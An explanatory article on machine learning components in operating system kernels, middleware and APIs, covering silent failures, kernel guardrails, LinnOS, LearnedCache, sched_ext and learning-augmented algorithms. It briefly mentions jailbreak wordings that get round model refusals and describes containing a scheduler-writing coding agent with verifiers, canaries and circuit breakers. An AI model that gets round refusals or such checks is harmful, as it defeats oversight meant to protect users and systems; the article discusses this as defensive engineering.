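# Machine learning models inside operating systems, middleware and APIs: safety, reliability and assurance

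## What changes when a program contains a learned model

Most software follows rules that programmers wrote, but more and more programs also contain a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Such components help laptops choose which processor core should run a task and help websites tell human visitors from automated ones. Ordinary code supplies their inputs and acts on their outputs.

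Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, called weights, until its outputs fit a set of examples. Inference means running the trained model on an input to get an output. A feature is a measured property that the model takes as input, such as the number of links in an email or the age of the sender's domain. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and its training data. It is common in spam filtering because spammers keep changing what they write. A language model predicts the next word or word fragment in a text, and training on very large collections of writing enables it to answer questions, write code and follow instructions.

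The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls the hardware, dividing memory and processor time among other programs. Middleware sits between applications and the systems beneath them. One example is a proxy that inspects web requests before they reach a site. An API (application programming interface) is the set of calls through which one program uses another. Many applications use a language model this way, sending text over the internet to a supplier that runs the model and returns text.

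### Specifications and error rates

A function that sorts a list of numbers has a short and complete specification. The output must contain exactly the numbers in the input, and no number may be larger than the one after it. Anyone can check both conditions for any input, and a single failure proves that the function has a bug.

Nobody can write down exactly which emails count as spam. If they could, a programmer could turn that definition into code instead of training a model. To test a spam classifier, developers collect, say, 10,000 emails that people have labelled, run the model on them and count 200 mistakes, an error rate of 2%. That figure is an average over the sample. It doesn't show which of tomorrow's emails the model will get wrong, and it stops applying once those emails differ enough from the sample.

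In *Specifications*, Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) distinguish the description of a task from the means of checking an answer. The equation x³ − x = 0 serves as both, because anyone can check a proposed answer by substituting it for x. Programmers check ordinary software with unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual functions. A request to a language model is often ambiguous, and often only a person who knows the context can judge the reply.

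The loss matters most when programmers combine parts, because they build large systems by relying on each part's specification without reading its code. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) illustrates this with a program that computes taxes in three steps: income, deductions and the text of the return. If the return is wrong, a programmer can find the faulty step by checking each step's output against the input it received. Repairing that step should never make a correct return wrong.

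In 2017, Besmira Nushi and colleagues analysed a system that writes captions for photographs. One model lists the objects in the picture, a language model writes 500 candidate sentences, and a ranking model picks one. For one photograph the result was "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector had reported, with low confidence, a blender that was not there. The language model had produced an odd sentence from the list, and the ranker had chosen it despite the detector's low confidence. Nobody could say which model to repair. Another photograph got a caption about a teddy bear on a computer, although there was no computer. When the researchers replaced the detector's list with a perfect one, the caption got worse and mentioned a person wearing glasses, whom the detector had never listed. The later models worked tolerably with a flawed list, but there was no guarantee that they would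 work better with a correct one. Similarly, within a single model, changing one feature can alter the effect of all the others.

Kästner and colleagues note that ordinary software already has some of this problem. Most specifications are informal and incomplete, and components that work separately can still fail together. For example, two WordPress plugins, one for weather icons and one for smileys, can each work alone but garble a blog post when used together. However, a programmer could, if necessary, specify what an ordinary function should do and so determine which component is at fault, but could not do this for a learned spam filter.

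Unit tests become much less informative for the same reason. Breck, Cai and colleagues, who drew up 28 tests and monitoring checks from their experience at Google, note that specific tests are hard to write when nobody can state a model's predictions in advance. A team can write a test that specifies the right answer for one email, but a retrained model that fails it may still be better overall, so the failure does not prove a bug. Most teams therefore test against a threshold, such as 98% correct on the 10,000 emails. Two versions that each score 98% can still disagree on as many as 400 emails, if each makes its 200 mistakes on different emails.

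Version numbers also carry less information. Under semantic versioning, a common convention, publishers change the first number of a version such as 2.1.0 to warn users that their programs may break. Publishers can give that warning honestly only by comparing the new behaviour with some stated promise. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) examined 52,227 language models on Hugging Face, the largest public registry of models, and found 148 naming practices. Neither the version name nor the documentation reflected 40.87% of the changes to weight files. Major releases contained 31 changes on average and minor releases 10, but the kinds of change did not differ significantly. The study did not measure how many applications broke as a result, but it does show that a developer who sees "v2" in a model's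 name learns little about whether the upgrade is safe.

### Loud and silent failures

A loud failure produces a signal that ordinary monitoring detects, such as a crash or an error code. Linux now lets an application load its own scheduler, the code that decides which task runs next. *Polymorph* (2026) describes how, if that scheduler reports an error or leaves tasks waiting too long, the kernel unloads it and returns to the default one. Recovery can be automatic because the kernel can detect both faults.

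A silent failure is a wrong output that raises no error, so the rest of the program uses it. (Older writing on dependable computing uses the same phrase for a service that delivers nothing.) In *FailureAtlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) describe one from their tests of a gateway, a program that forwards requests to several suppliers of language models. Two processes were handling the same conversation. Each read the history, added a turn and wrote the history back, and the later write erased the earlier turn. Every request returned HTTP 200, the web's code for success, and speed and error rates looked normal. Pandey and Singh noticed the failure only because a separate measure of the conversation's consistency had dropped. The bug was an old and ordinary one, but it was hard to see because the model produced fluent replies from an incomplete history.

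Pandey and Singh argue that silent failures also last longer, because no alarm prompts anyone to repair them. They work for a gateway vendor, and their catalogue has five entries, two of them silent, so it shows how such failures arise but not how common they are.

A wrong output usually spreads the way it does in this invented example. A shop's refund program calls a model that returns a fraud score between 0 and 1, and it pays automatically whenever the score is below 0.2. Another team changes the order form, and the age of the customer's account no longer reaches the model. A software library fills in a typical value of three years, so an account opened that morning gets a score of 0.04. The refund program sends the money and records the model's estimate as a fact, writing "low risk" in the customer's file, where other programs will read it. The score passes every check despite the bad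 input, because it is a number of the right type in the right range.

Real systems contain similar mistakes. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) lists eleven defects in one system for detecting AI-generated images, and in nine of them the code represented a failure as a value from the normal output range. Every detector originally returned 0.0 when it could not decode a file, so an unreadable file got the same score as an image that a detector had examined and rated at zero. The list covers one team and one codebase, and the paper presents it as a hypothesis about a type of fault.

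The network company Cloudflare keeps the two cases apart in the scores it gives to web requests. It reserves 0 for requests that the system did not evaluate, and its documentation warns that a 0 does not mean the request is safe or human. That is a better design, but it still depends on each caller having read the warning, because a rule that acts on every score below 30 will also act on the unevaluated requests.

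More testing helps less than one might hope. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) analyses eight weeks of incidents in a working agent system, in which a language model carries out multi-step tasks by calling tools. Thousands of tests and hundreds of other checks prevented none of the new silent incidents, although they stopped 87% from happening again. The most effective way to detect the incidents was to have a person read the output. The finding that tests prevented no new incidents is partly a result of the method, since a fault that a test stops in time never becomes an incident and so isn't counted. The 87% is probably more useful, because it shows that tests are good at catching silent failures that someone has already understood.

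### The layers, from the kernel to the assistant

Learned components sit at every level of a modern computer system, from the kernel up. Thread Director, a feature of Intel processors, uses machine learning to advise the operating system on where to run each thread, a single stream of instructions within a program. *Scheduled Disclosure* (Chun, Siu and Paccagnella, 2025) reports that most Intel desktop and mobile processors since 2021 have used it. The hardware sorts running threads into classes by the instructions they execute. For each class, a table that the operating system's scheduler can consult rates each core from 0 to 255 on performance and on energy efficiency. Research prototypes go further. *LearnedCache* (2026) puts small models inside the Linux kernel to choose which blocks of file data to drop from memory, and reports up to 44% more application throughput than with the kernel's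 own methods.

Learned models also run in proxies and other middleware. Cloudflare's *Bot management* scores web requests from 1 to 99 on their way to a customer's site, partly by machine learning, and the customer's rules can act on the score. *LAVA* (2024) describes a model used in data centres to predict how long a virtual machine will run, so that a scheduler can place it on a suitable server. A version has been in production since early 2024. Its engineers first considered running the model on separate servers, but then built it into the scheduler's program file.

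The serving stack sits above the middleware and consists of the routers, compilers, numerical libraries and hardware that run a model and return its output. Pandey and Singh report that organisations send millions of requests a day to language models through LiteLLM, an open-source gateway in this stack. The application's programmers see only the API on top. OpenAI's API, for instance, can make a language model reply in a data format the programmer specifies. Stoica and colleagues point out that such formats mostly constrain a reply's syntax and leave its meaning unchecked.

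Application code uses a model's reply in ways that affect customers. Air Canada's customer service chatbot gave wrong information about a refund, and the airline later had to honour what the chatbot had promised. Search engines and the assistants in phones and PCs form the top layer. Google's AI Overviews, for example, are paragraphs written by a language model and shown above the search results. A single question to an assistant may pass through every layer below, and a fault in any of them can give the user a wrong answer that is still well written.

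### Does safety belong to the model or to the system?

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argued that, with a few exceptions, calling a model safe means little, because safety depends on where and how someone uses the model. Their main example is the phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link. The text may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline, while the harm lies in the linked web page, which the model that writes the email never receives. A supplier could prevent such emails only by making the model refuse to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences outside the model, in email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

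They make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated sexual abuse material involving children, and want suppliers to train models to refuse it. They first listed intimate images made without consent as well, but withdrew the example after a reader objected that the request doesn't show whether the person consented. A supplier can still have the model refuse all nudity, which they consider a worthwhile trade-off.

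Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system, and that blanket statements for either side do not help. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. A safety property can be part of the model when a judge can assess it from the request and the output alone. For example, training can put refusal to produce abuse material in the weights, so that every product built on the model has it, including products whose makers never considered the problem. However, users find wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get round a refusal, and an integrator who trains the model further can weaken it by accident. An attacker can also stay within the rules by asking for accurate summaries of news stories and adding misleading context afterwards.

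Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse and thought their argument applied less strongly to accidents. But accidents are the larger worry for a scheduler or a refund program, and safety engineers reached a similar conclusion about accidents long before language models existed. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) restate that conclusion for AI, writing that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, because the danger lies in how the components interact. They accept that good benchmark results and robustness tests are necessary but deny that these establish safety. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes the same objection to the International AI Safety Report, a survey of research on AI risks that defined the safety of an AI system as avoiding harmful outputs.

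One of Kroll and colleagues' cases concerns Boeing's 737 MAX airliner and involves no machine learning. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem in the airliner had already performed well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal accidents followed. The subsystem's good record in the tanker was poor evidence about how it would perform in the airliner. The same holds for the shop's fraud model. If a clerk reads each case before the money goes out, a wrong score of 0.04 may waste a few minutes of the clerk's time; if the program pays automatically, the shop loses the price of the order. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, would have to cover the clerk as well as the model.

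## Learned decisions inside the operating system kernel

An operating system kernel makes thousands of decisions a second, and each has to take effect almost at once, so nobody can review them individually beforehand. Programmers therefore write the rules in advance. Most are heuristics, rules of thumb that work well for typical programs, and some are old. *LDOS*, an article from the operating systems research society SIGOPS about a project at four American universities, points out that Linux still relies on a scheduling algorithm first proposed in 1995 and a network control method it adopted 20 years ago.

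A learned policy replaces a hand-written rule with a model that makes the same recurring decision, such as which data to drop from memory. One reason to try this is that hand-written rules also fail. Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, cite measurements in which Linux took up to half a second to allocate one large block of memory, and others in which it left processor cores idle while tasks waited to run. A model can also use more features than a programmer would, and it can fit its decisions to the programs a particular machine runs.

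### Which decisions, and what limits them

Researchers have built learned policies for storage, memory, scheduling and networking. In storage, a model predicts whether a drive will respond slowly. In memory management, a model selects which file data to evict. *Machine Learning (ML) library in Linux kernel* (Dubeyko, 2026) describes an earlier scheduling project in which researchers trained a model outside the kernel, then ran it inside to decide which tasks to move between processors.

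In networking, learned models are usually applied to congestion control, which sets how fast a computer sends data so that it uses the available capacity without overloading the network. A learned controller called Orca leaves moment-to-moment control to Cubic, Linux's default method, and uses a model to make adjustments only at longer intervals, which preserves much of Cubic's predictable behaviour. Saxena and colleagues consider this a good solution, but one that does not transfer to other problems because it depends on how congestion control works. They also cite evidence that a learned controller can suddenly stop using most of its bandwidth and fail to recover.

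Time is the tightest limit on all of these policies. A read from a solid-state drive takes roughly 100 microseconds (millionths of a second), so a model that needed 50 microseconds to predict the drive's speed would make every read take 50% longer. One solution is to split the work between the kernel and user space, where ordinary programs run. LiteFlow, a system Dubeyko describes, runs a neural network in the kernel to make fast decisions and adjusts the network in user space.

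Running in the kernel also limits the arithmetic a model can use. Most models multiply fractional numbers with floating-point instructions. Kernel code normally avoids these instructions because the kernel would have to save and restore the interrupted program's floating-point values each time it used them. Developers can convert a model to use whole numbers, but Dubeyko warns that this makes it less accurate.

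Training data is scarce because the measurements are spread across separate parts of the kernel, and collecting them many times a second slows the machine. Linux's processor scheduler, for example, does not use measurements from the storage or network code, although tasks often stall while they wait for a drive or a message. The SIGOPS article proposes generating artificial data, but reports that existing language models do not produce data that is realistic or varied enough. Some policies also need to learn by trying decisions out, which is hard to allow in a kernel that other programs depend on.

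### LinnOS: predicting a slow drive

Solid-state drives are usually fast but sometimes pause for internal housekeeping, such as clearing out old data. The operating system gets no warning of these pauses. In *LinnOS*, Hao, Toksoz and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to predict, for each request, whether a pause would delay it.

LinnOS works in storage clusters that keep copies of the same data, called replicas, on several drives. When a program requests data, the LinnOS model uses the recent history of accesses to classify the request as fast or slow. If the model predicts that the request will be fast, the operating system sends it to the drive as usual. Otherwise, the system revokes the request and sends it to a replica. Hao and colleagues report accuracy of 87 to 97% and average latencies 9.6 to 79.6% lower than with heuristics and hedging (sending a duplicate request when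 the first takes too long).

Accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model helps. If 5% of requests would be slow, a model that always predicts "fast" is right 95% of the time but avoids none of the slow requests. Saxena and colleagues call the harmful error a false submit, in which the model predicts a fast access and the system sends the request to a drive that turns out to be slow. Suppose a fast access takes 100 microseconds and a slow one takes 2,000. If one submitted request in 20 is a false submit, the average access time is 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 2,000 = 195 microseconds, almost double the fast time. When Saxena and colleagues ran LinnOS themselves, its model failed to predict slow accesses accurately and performance suffered.

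The system can count false submits, where the model wrongly predicts a fast access, because the kernel can time the drive's late response. When the model wrongly predicts a slow access, the request goes to the replica and nobody measures how quickly the first drive would have responded, so the system can't count these errors.

### LearnedCache: choosing what to forget

Linux keeps file data in spare memory, called the page cache, because reading from memory is much faster than reading from a drive. When the cache is full, the kernel must evict some of its pages, which are usually 4,096 bytes each. The ideal choice is the page that no program will need for the longest time, which no real policy can know. In tests on recorded traffic from Twitter's caches, *LearnedCache* found that the simple policies in Linux had hit rates (the share of requests the cache can answer without going to the drive)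 up to 40 percentage points below this ideal.

Page eviction is a relatively safe decision to leave to a model. If the model evicts the wrong page, a later read will be slower, but the kernel can always fetch the page again.

*LearnedCache* puts its model into the kernel through eBPF (often shortened to BPF), a Linux facility that runs small programs inside the kernel after a verifier has checked that they cannot crash it, read forbidden memory or loop forever. A tracing program first records how a workload uses its pages. From the recording it computes nine features for each page, including the gaps between the page's recent accesses, the gaps between accesses to its file, the file's size, and how often the page and the file have been used lately. The model then learns to predict whether a program will use the page again within a set time after the moment of eviction, equal to the average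 time that a page stays in the cache.

The model is a single perceptron, about the simplest neural network there is. It gives a probability of reuse

p = σ(x · w + b),

where x holds the inputs, w the learned weights and b a constant, while σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The kernel never has to compute this formula. Training divides each feature into at most ten ranges, learns one weight per range and converts the weights to whole numbers. Since each feature of a page falls into exactly one range, the score becomes

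score = b + w₁(r₁) + w₂(r₂) + … + w₉(r₉),

where rᵢ is the range that feature i falls into. That takes nine table lookups and some addition. A higher score always means a higher probability, so the kernel can compare scores and skip σ.

Two policies use the score. The first, which takes less computation, checks the oldest page in the cache and keeps it longer if its score is above a threshold. The second scores many more pages than it needs to evict, for example 30 times as many, and evicts those with the lowest scores.

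On six standard database workloads, with a 100 GiB database and 10 GiB of memory, the higher-overhead policy with a factor of 30 beat both of the kernel's own policies on all but one, by up to 40%. The lower-overhead policy did slightly worse than the kernel's. The model's advantage over specialised hand-written policies was smaller. It beat them by about 13% on the two workloads with the most writing, where the database's own housekeeping makes past use a weaker guide to future use. On three others, the best hand-written policies matched or slightly beat it.

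The five Twitter recordings were harder because memory could hold only a tenth of the data and evictions were constant. The policy that needed more computation was too slow to be usable. The other policy performed best on three of the recordings, but the kernel's newest policy beat it on the remaining two.

The gain of up to 44% is therefore over general-purpose rules, and an administrator who knew the workload could have got much of it by choosing a better heuristic. Each workload also had its own model, trained and tested on that same workload, which leaves distribution shift almost untested. *LearnedCache* lists as an open question whether a model trained on one stretch of real traffic would still perform well later.

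### The proposal for a machine learning library in Linux

LearnedCache makes a model small enough to fit the kernel's limits. Viacheslav Dubeyko, an engineer at IBM, instead proposed keeping the model outside the kernel, in a set of patches he posted to the Linux mailing list as a request for comments in February 2026. Two months earlier, the description of a Linux Plumbers Conference session, *ML applications in Linux kernel* (2025), had called machine learning in the kernel an "inevitable step".

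In this design the model runs in user space, where it can use Python and floating-point arithmetic. Each part of the kernel that uses the model does so through a proxy, a piece of kernel code that publishes training data, receives and applies the model's recommendations, and estimates whether they helped. The proxy sends this estimate back so that the model can correct itself.

Four modes determine how far the kernel follows the model's recommendations. In learning mode, the kernel tries them on some operations to find out how good they are. In collaboration mode, it uses them for half of all operations. Recommendation mode is for a mature model that does better than the hand-written algorithm, and the proxy can return to learning mode if the recommendations get worse. In emergency mode, the kernel does not use the model because the load is too high or the recommendations are useless. Dubeyko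 sets no thresholds for moving between the modes.

Other developers wanted to see the library work first. Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, asked for documentation and a real user. Dubeyko answered that so far there was only a test driver that generated random numbers. Barry Song asked for a measured improvement over a well-designed kernel algorithm, and Dubeyko named two planned uses: garbage collection in certain file systems and an extension of DAMON, a Linux tool that monitors memory access.

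Jan Kara, a kernel developer at SUSE, objected that the design looked like a general way to hand any kernel decision to a user-space program, with the machine learning almost incidental. Kara added that Linux already has several ways to do this, and that they are "rather painful, prone to deadlocks, security issues etc." unless the task is narrow and well defined. Dubeyko replied that the library would pass data between the kernel and the user-space program, and that the kernel would decide when and how to apply a recommendation.

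Kara's worry about deadlock, in which parts of a system wait for each other forever, concerned the garbage collector. The file systems in question write changed data to a new place and leave the old version behind, so their storage areas gradually fill with a mixture of current and outdated blocks. A garbage collector picks an area, copies the current blocks elsewhere and frees the rest. Dubeyko wanted a model to pick the area. If memory is full of data waiting to go to the drive, the kernel must write that data out to free memory. The file system needs free space for the write, so the garbage collector has to run, but it must first wait for the model's choice. The model is an ordinary program and may need memory to make that choice. If it does, the model waits for memory that the kernel cannot free until the model has chosen.

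Dubeyko answered that garbage collection usually runs in the background, and that the kernel would check each recommendation before moving any data. Kara called this the easy case. When writing is heavy, the collector cannot keep up and all writes wait for it, so the kernel would need its own fallback and logic to decide when to use it, "which all gets kind of hairy". Emergency mode could serve as this fallback if the kernel can enter it without waiting for the model. Developers would still have to write and test that logic for each file system.

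Chris Mason, another kernel developer, thought Dubeyko was reinventing BPF, which can already inspect the kernel, exchange data with applications and override some kernel functions. Mason estimated that some BPF code would provide 99% of what Dubeyko wanted. Mason wanted extensive data about one part of the kernel and a working prototype that made better decisions than the existing code before discussing the library at the developers' annual summit. A day later, Kara asked for examples, and Dubeyko promised to build real uses for the library.

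On 11 February, Dubeyko was about to start work on the DAMON extension. The paper published in March still listed both uses as future work, and there has been no sign since of a merged version or a measured gain.

BPF works for scheduling, where Linux has an official interface. *Controlling memory-management with BPF*, a summary of a session at the 2026 summit, reports that developers had proposed many BPF interfaces for memory management but none had reached the main version of Linux. LearnedCache therefore needs a modified kernel, and anyone who follows Mason's advice for a cache policy can build a prototype but can't yet ship it in standard Linux.

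Aydin (2026), in *[RFC PATCH 0/3] Neural Storage Driver*, presented a smaller proposal in July 2026, with about 480 lines of kernel code that learn which part of a file a program tends to read next and load it early. On one type of drive, Aydin measured 18.8% less time for searches in a 4 GB database and 22.6% more throughput for sequential reading. Random reading did not change beyond noise. These are the developer's own benchmarks, but they are closer to what Song and Mason had asked for. The predictor runs inside the kernel, so it never waits for a user-space program.

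### Runtime guardrails

A runtime guardrail is a stated property that the system checks while it runs, together with an action to take when the property fails. Saxena and colleagues propose a common format for guardrails in the kernel. They assume that learned policies will violate these properties fairly routinely, so the system needs a way to recover by itself in addition to reporting violations to a developer.

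They define six kinds of property:

| Property | What the guardrail checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P1, familiar inputs | Inputs still resemble the training data | The range and quartiles of each feature |
| P2, robust decisions | Similar inputs lead to similar outputs | A congestion controller does not overreact to noisy measurements |
| P3, legal outputs | The output is within allowed bounds | A memory allocation fits in the available memory |
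| P4, decision quality | The decisions perform well enough | A cache policy gets more hits than random eviction |
| P5, overhead | The model saves more time than it uses | Inference time against the gain in speed |
| P6, fairness and liveness | The system's general goals still hold | No ready task waits more than 100 milliseconds |

P1 covers the model's inputs, P2 and P3 cover its decisions, and P4 to P6 cover how the system behaves afterwards. P4 to P6 could apply equally to hand-written policies. Saxena and colleagues admit that ordinary kernels also violate such properties, and compare learned policies to driverless cars, which people hold to a higher standard than human drivers.

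The first of four actions, REPORT (A1), records what happened for later study but corrects nothing, so it suits early warnings such as a slow drift in the inputs. REPLACE (A2) switches to a fallback, usually the old heuristic. This is often easy because most heuristics need little history and can work immediately. RETRAIN (A3) starts training on newer data, which happens outside the running system and takes time. DEPRIORITIZE (A4) lowers the priority of some tasks or kills them to free resources. It is drastic, and Saxena and colleagues recommend it mainly for cases with no usable fallback.

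A developer writes each guardrail as a trigger, a rule and an action. The trigger sets when the rule is checked, either at regular intervals or whenever the kernel calls a certain function. Software then turns the guardrail into a monitor inside the kernel, as an eBPF program or a kernel module. The monitors share a small store of measurements, because some figures, such as the average delay across all of memory management, combine data from many places.

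In the worked example, a guardrail for LinnOS checks once a second that the rate of false submits is at most 0.05. If the rate is higher, the guardrail sets a variable that disables the model, and the system returns to its default behaviour. In a test run, average latency fell after the guardrail fired and stayed below that of LinnOS without a guardrail.

This demonstration covers one model. The 5% threshold needs more justification. If the rate counts false submits among all requests, and 5% of requests are slow, a useless model that always predicts "fast" would barely pass. A sensible threshold depends on how often the drives are slow, which changes with the workload. The example rule also has no condition for turning the model back on, so a brief disturbance could disable the model until someone intervenes.

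Most guardrails detect a problem only after it has begun. If a guardrail checks once a second and each read takes 100 microseconds, a program could make 10,000 consecutive reads before the guardrail responds. More frequent checks shorten the delay but use more processor time, which is one kind of overhead that P5 is meant to limit. Some caching algorithms have proved worst-case bounds on how much bad predictions can hurt performance, whereas a guardrail of this kind mainly limits how long a bad policy keeps running.

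Guardrails can also conflict. If one lowers the priority of tasks that use too much memory and another raises the priority of tasks that have waited too long, a task's priority could rise and fall indefinitely. Saxena and colleagues name this kind of oscillation as an open problem.

Attackers can also exploit the safeguards. Saxena and colleagues warn that a malicious program could deliberately trigger the guardrail to force frequent retraining. By the same logic, a program that deliberately slowed drives might get the LinnOS model switched off for everyone else on the machine.

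### Watchdogs, callbacks and verified training

Linux already has one such safeguard in sched_ext, the part of the kernel that accepts schedulers written as BPF programs. A watchdog restores the default scheduler when a loaded one fails or leaves tasks waiting. *Extensible Scheduler Class*, in the Linux kernel documentation, states that the system keeps its integrity whatever the loaded scheduler does. An administrator can also restore the default scheduler with a special key combination, and the kernel saves debugging information when the loaded scheduler causes an error. If the loaded scheduler picks a processor on which a task may not run, the kernel silently chooses another and increases a counter.

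In the guardrail framework's terms, sched_ext checks liveness (P6) and, in part, whether outputs are legal (P3), and its action is REPLACE. It does not check decision quality, so a scheduler that runs every task in time but wastes a third of the machine's capacity stays loaded. The advantage of fixed checks is that nobody has to choose a property or remember to switch it on, and they protect the system from both learned and hand-written schedulers.

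Companies use sched_ext at large scale, so far mostly without learning. Meta reported in July 2026 that it had deployed a custom scheduler, with no learned model, on the servers that choose advertisements, a service that handles more than 5 million requests a second. Engineers specified which threads matter most for a quick response, and the scheduler divides the processors between urgent and less urgent work. Together with a newer kernel, it cut the delay of the slowest 1% of requests in one stage by 28%. Later updates to the policy reduced the delay by another 60%, and each took days to deploy instead of months. As with LearnedCache, much of the benefit researchers hope to get from learning may come from fitting the policy to the workload, which people can also do by hand where the workload is large enough to justify their time.

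Microsoft's SOL, from 2022, is a framework for learned components on cloud servers. The developer writes functions that validate inputs, assess outputs, measure performance and limit the damage when something goes wrong, and SOL calls them at the right moments. Saxena and colleagues, who propose an alternative framework, make two criticisms. SOL leaves the performance checks to the developer, and writing good ones takes significant effort. Each check also covers only one learned component, so the checks miss properties, such as fairness, that several components affect together. The second criticism seems stronger, because their own framework also needs somebody to decide what counts as good performance, as the 5% rule shows.

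Developers can also act earlier, during training. The SIGOPS article describes Canopy, a method for learned congestion control that uses a formal verifier, a program that tries to prove mathematically that a stated property holds. Training uses the results of these proof attempts to steer the model towards behaviour that satisfies the property. A proof can cover a whole range of situations at once, including some that testing would have missed. But the verifier needs a mathematical description of the system around the model. Such descriptions are hard to write for an operating system and are only approximate, so Saxena and colleagues conclude that a system with verified models would still need monitoring while it runs.

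### Language models that write schedulers

All of these policies run a model for each decision or batch of decisions. A language model is far too slow for that, but it can write a policy's code in advance, so that the kernel runs ordinary code without inference. *Towards Agentic OS* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents SchedCP, a system of this kind for Linux schedulers.

In 2025, researchers asked Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, to write a very simple scheduler starting from an empty folder. One of three attempts succeeded. That attempt took 33 minutes, 221 calls to the language model and about $6. The researchers estimated that an expert would need five minutes. On some workloads the result was slower than Linux's default scheduler. The agent also needed full administrator rights and could have crashed the machine during testing. Coding agents have improved a great deal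 since then, so the cost and success rate are out of date, but a better agent with the same rights could still crash the machine.

SchedCP therefore places a series of checks between the agent and the kernel. The agent studies the workload, looks for a suitable scheduler in a library of earlier ones, and adapts it or writes a new one. The standard eBPF verifier then checks the code for memory errors and endless loops. That verifier knows nothing about scheduling and would accept a program that never runs certain tasks, so SchedCP adds its own analysis to look for starvation and unfairness. Code that passes runs in a small virtual machine, and after that in a canary deployment, a limited and closely watched first use. If performance drops, a circuit breaker restores the last scheduler that worked. The agent never receives administrator rights for any of this. (Using the kernel to limit an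 agent's other actions on a computer is a separate problem.)

Zheng and colleagues report that the Linux kernel compiled up to 1.79 times as fast and that throughput on a scheduling benchmark rose by a factor of 1.6. They also report that producing a scheduler cost one-thirteenth as much as it did with the unaided agent.

When generated code makes a bad decision, an engineer can read it, test it and find the line responsible, which is impractical with the weights of a neural network in the kernel. Generated code also avoids the limits on time and floating-point arithmetic that apply to such a network. Distribution shift is still a problem, because a scheduler written for compiling software may work badly for a database. That scheduler would still be valid code and might starve no task, so it would pass the static checks. Only measurements during the canary deployment or afterwards could reveal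 the problem, and only if they track the kind of performance that the database's users care about.

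## Algorithms that stay bounded when a prediction is wrong

A guardrail like the one for LinnOS switches a model off only after its mistakes have slowed the machine. Researchers can also design a decision rule so that no prediction, however wrong, can make performance worse than a proved limit. They call such rules algorithms with predictions, or learning-augmented algorithms, and most of the work dates from 2018 or later. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and examines how far its guarantees apply to running systems.

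### Measuring the damage

These rules have to act without knowing the future. A cache, for example, must evict a page before the next request arrives. To judge a rule, researchers compare its cost, ALG, with OPT, the lowest cost that anyone could achieve with full knowledge of the future. The rule has a competitive ratio of α if

ALG ≤ α · OPT

for every possible input. Some definitions also allow a fixed extra cost. If the rule makes random choices, ALG is its average cost over those choices.

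Suppose the rule also uses a prediction with error η. It is c-consistent if ALG ≤ c · OPT whenever the prediction is exactly right (η = 0), and r-robust if ALG ≤ r · OPT for every prediction. It is smooth if ALG ≤ f(η) · OPT, where f rises with the error. Smoothness alone does not guarantee robustness, because f may rise without limit.

### When to power down an idle device

The standard example is ski rental. A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for B, and does not know how many days the season will last. An idle device poses the same problem, with staying on as renting and powering down as buying. Suppose the device uses one unit of energy for every second it stays on, while powering down and restarting uses 100 units, however long it is off. If the device is idle for T seconds, the least energy it could use, OPT, is the smaller of T and 100.

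Without a prediction, the best fixed rule is to power down at the start of second 100. The device then uses at most 99 + 100 = 199 units of energy, just under twice OPT. Relying on a model's prediction alone can be far worse. If the model predicts a short idle period, the device stays on, and if it then sits idle for a weekend (172,800 seconds), it uses 1,728 times as much energy as necessary.

Using the model for only half the decisions, as in the collaboration mode of Dubeyko's proposed kernel library, would not solve this. Choosing at random between the model and the fixed rule would still use about 865 times the necessary energy on average over that weekend, and a longer idle period would increase the ratio.

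*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024, the full version of a 2018 paper) gives a rule that avoids this. The rule has a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, and a smaller λ means relying more on the model. If the model predicts at least B seconds, the device powers down at second λB. Otherwise it waits until second B/λ. With B = 100 and λ = 1/2, the device powers down at second 50 if the prediction is at least 100 seconds, and waits until second 200 if it is shorter.

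| Prediction | Actual idle time | Cost of the rule | OPT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 100 seconds or more | 49 + 100 = 149 | 100 | 1.49 |
| Long, wrong (worst case) | 50 seconds | 49 + 100 = 149 | 50 | 2.98 |
| Short, correct | Under 100 seconds | The idle time | The idle time | 1 |
| Short, wrong (worst case) | 200 seconds or more | 199 + 100 = 299 | 100 | 2.99 |

The proved bounds are 1.5 for a correct prediction and 3 for any prediction, and all four ratios respect them.

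The same arithmetic gives the general bounds. After a long prediction, the total energy used is at most λB + B. If the prediction was right, OPT is B and the ratio is 1 + λ. If it was wrong, the ratio is worst when the idle period ends just as the device powers down. OPT is then λB, so the ratio is (λB + B)/(λB) = 1 + 1/λ. After a short prediction, the total energy used is at most B/λ + B. If the idle period is in fact long, OPT is B and the ratio is again 1 + 1/λ. The rule is therefore (1 + λ)-consistent and (1 + 1/λ)-robust.

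Lowering λ from 1/2 to 1/10 makes the algorithm rely more on the model. This improves the bound for correct predictions from 1.5 to 1.1 but raises the bound for wrong ones from 3 to 11. If every result were exactly at its bound, and OPT were the same each time, the change would improve the average result only if the model were right more than 95% of the time. Zhao and colleagues report that, for large B, no deterministic rule can improve one of the two bounds without worsening the other.

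The rule is also smooth. Its ratio is at most 1 + λ + η/((1 − λ) · OPT), where η is the difference in seconds between the predicted and actual idle times. If the model predicts 110 seconds and the device is idle for 90, the bound is 1.94 and the actual ratio is 149/90, or 1.66.

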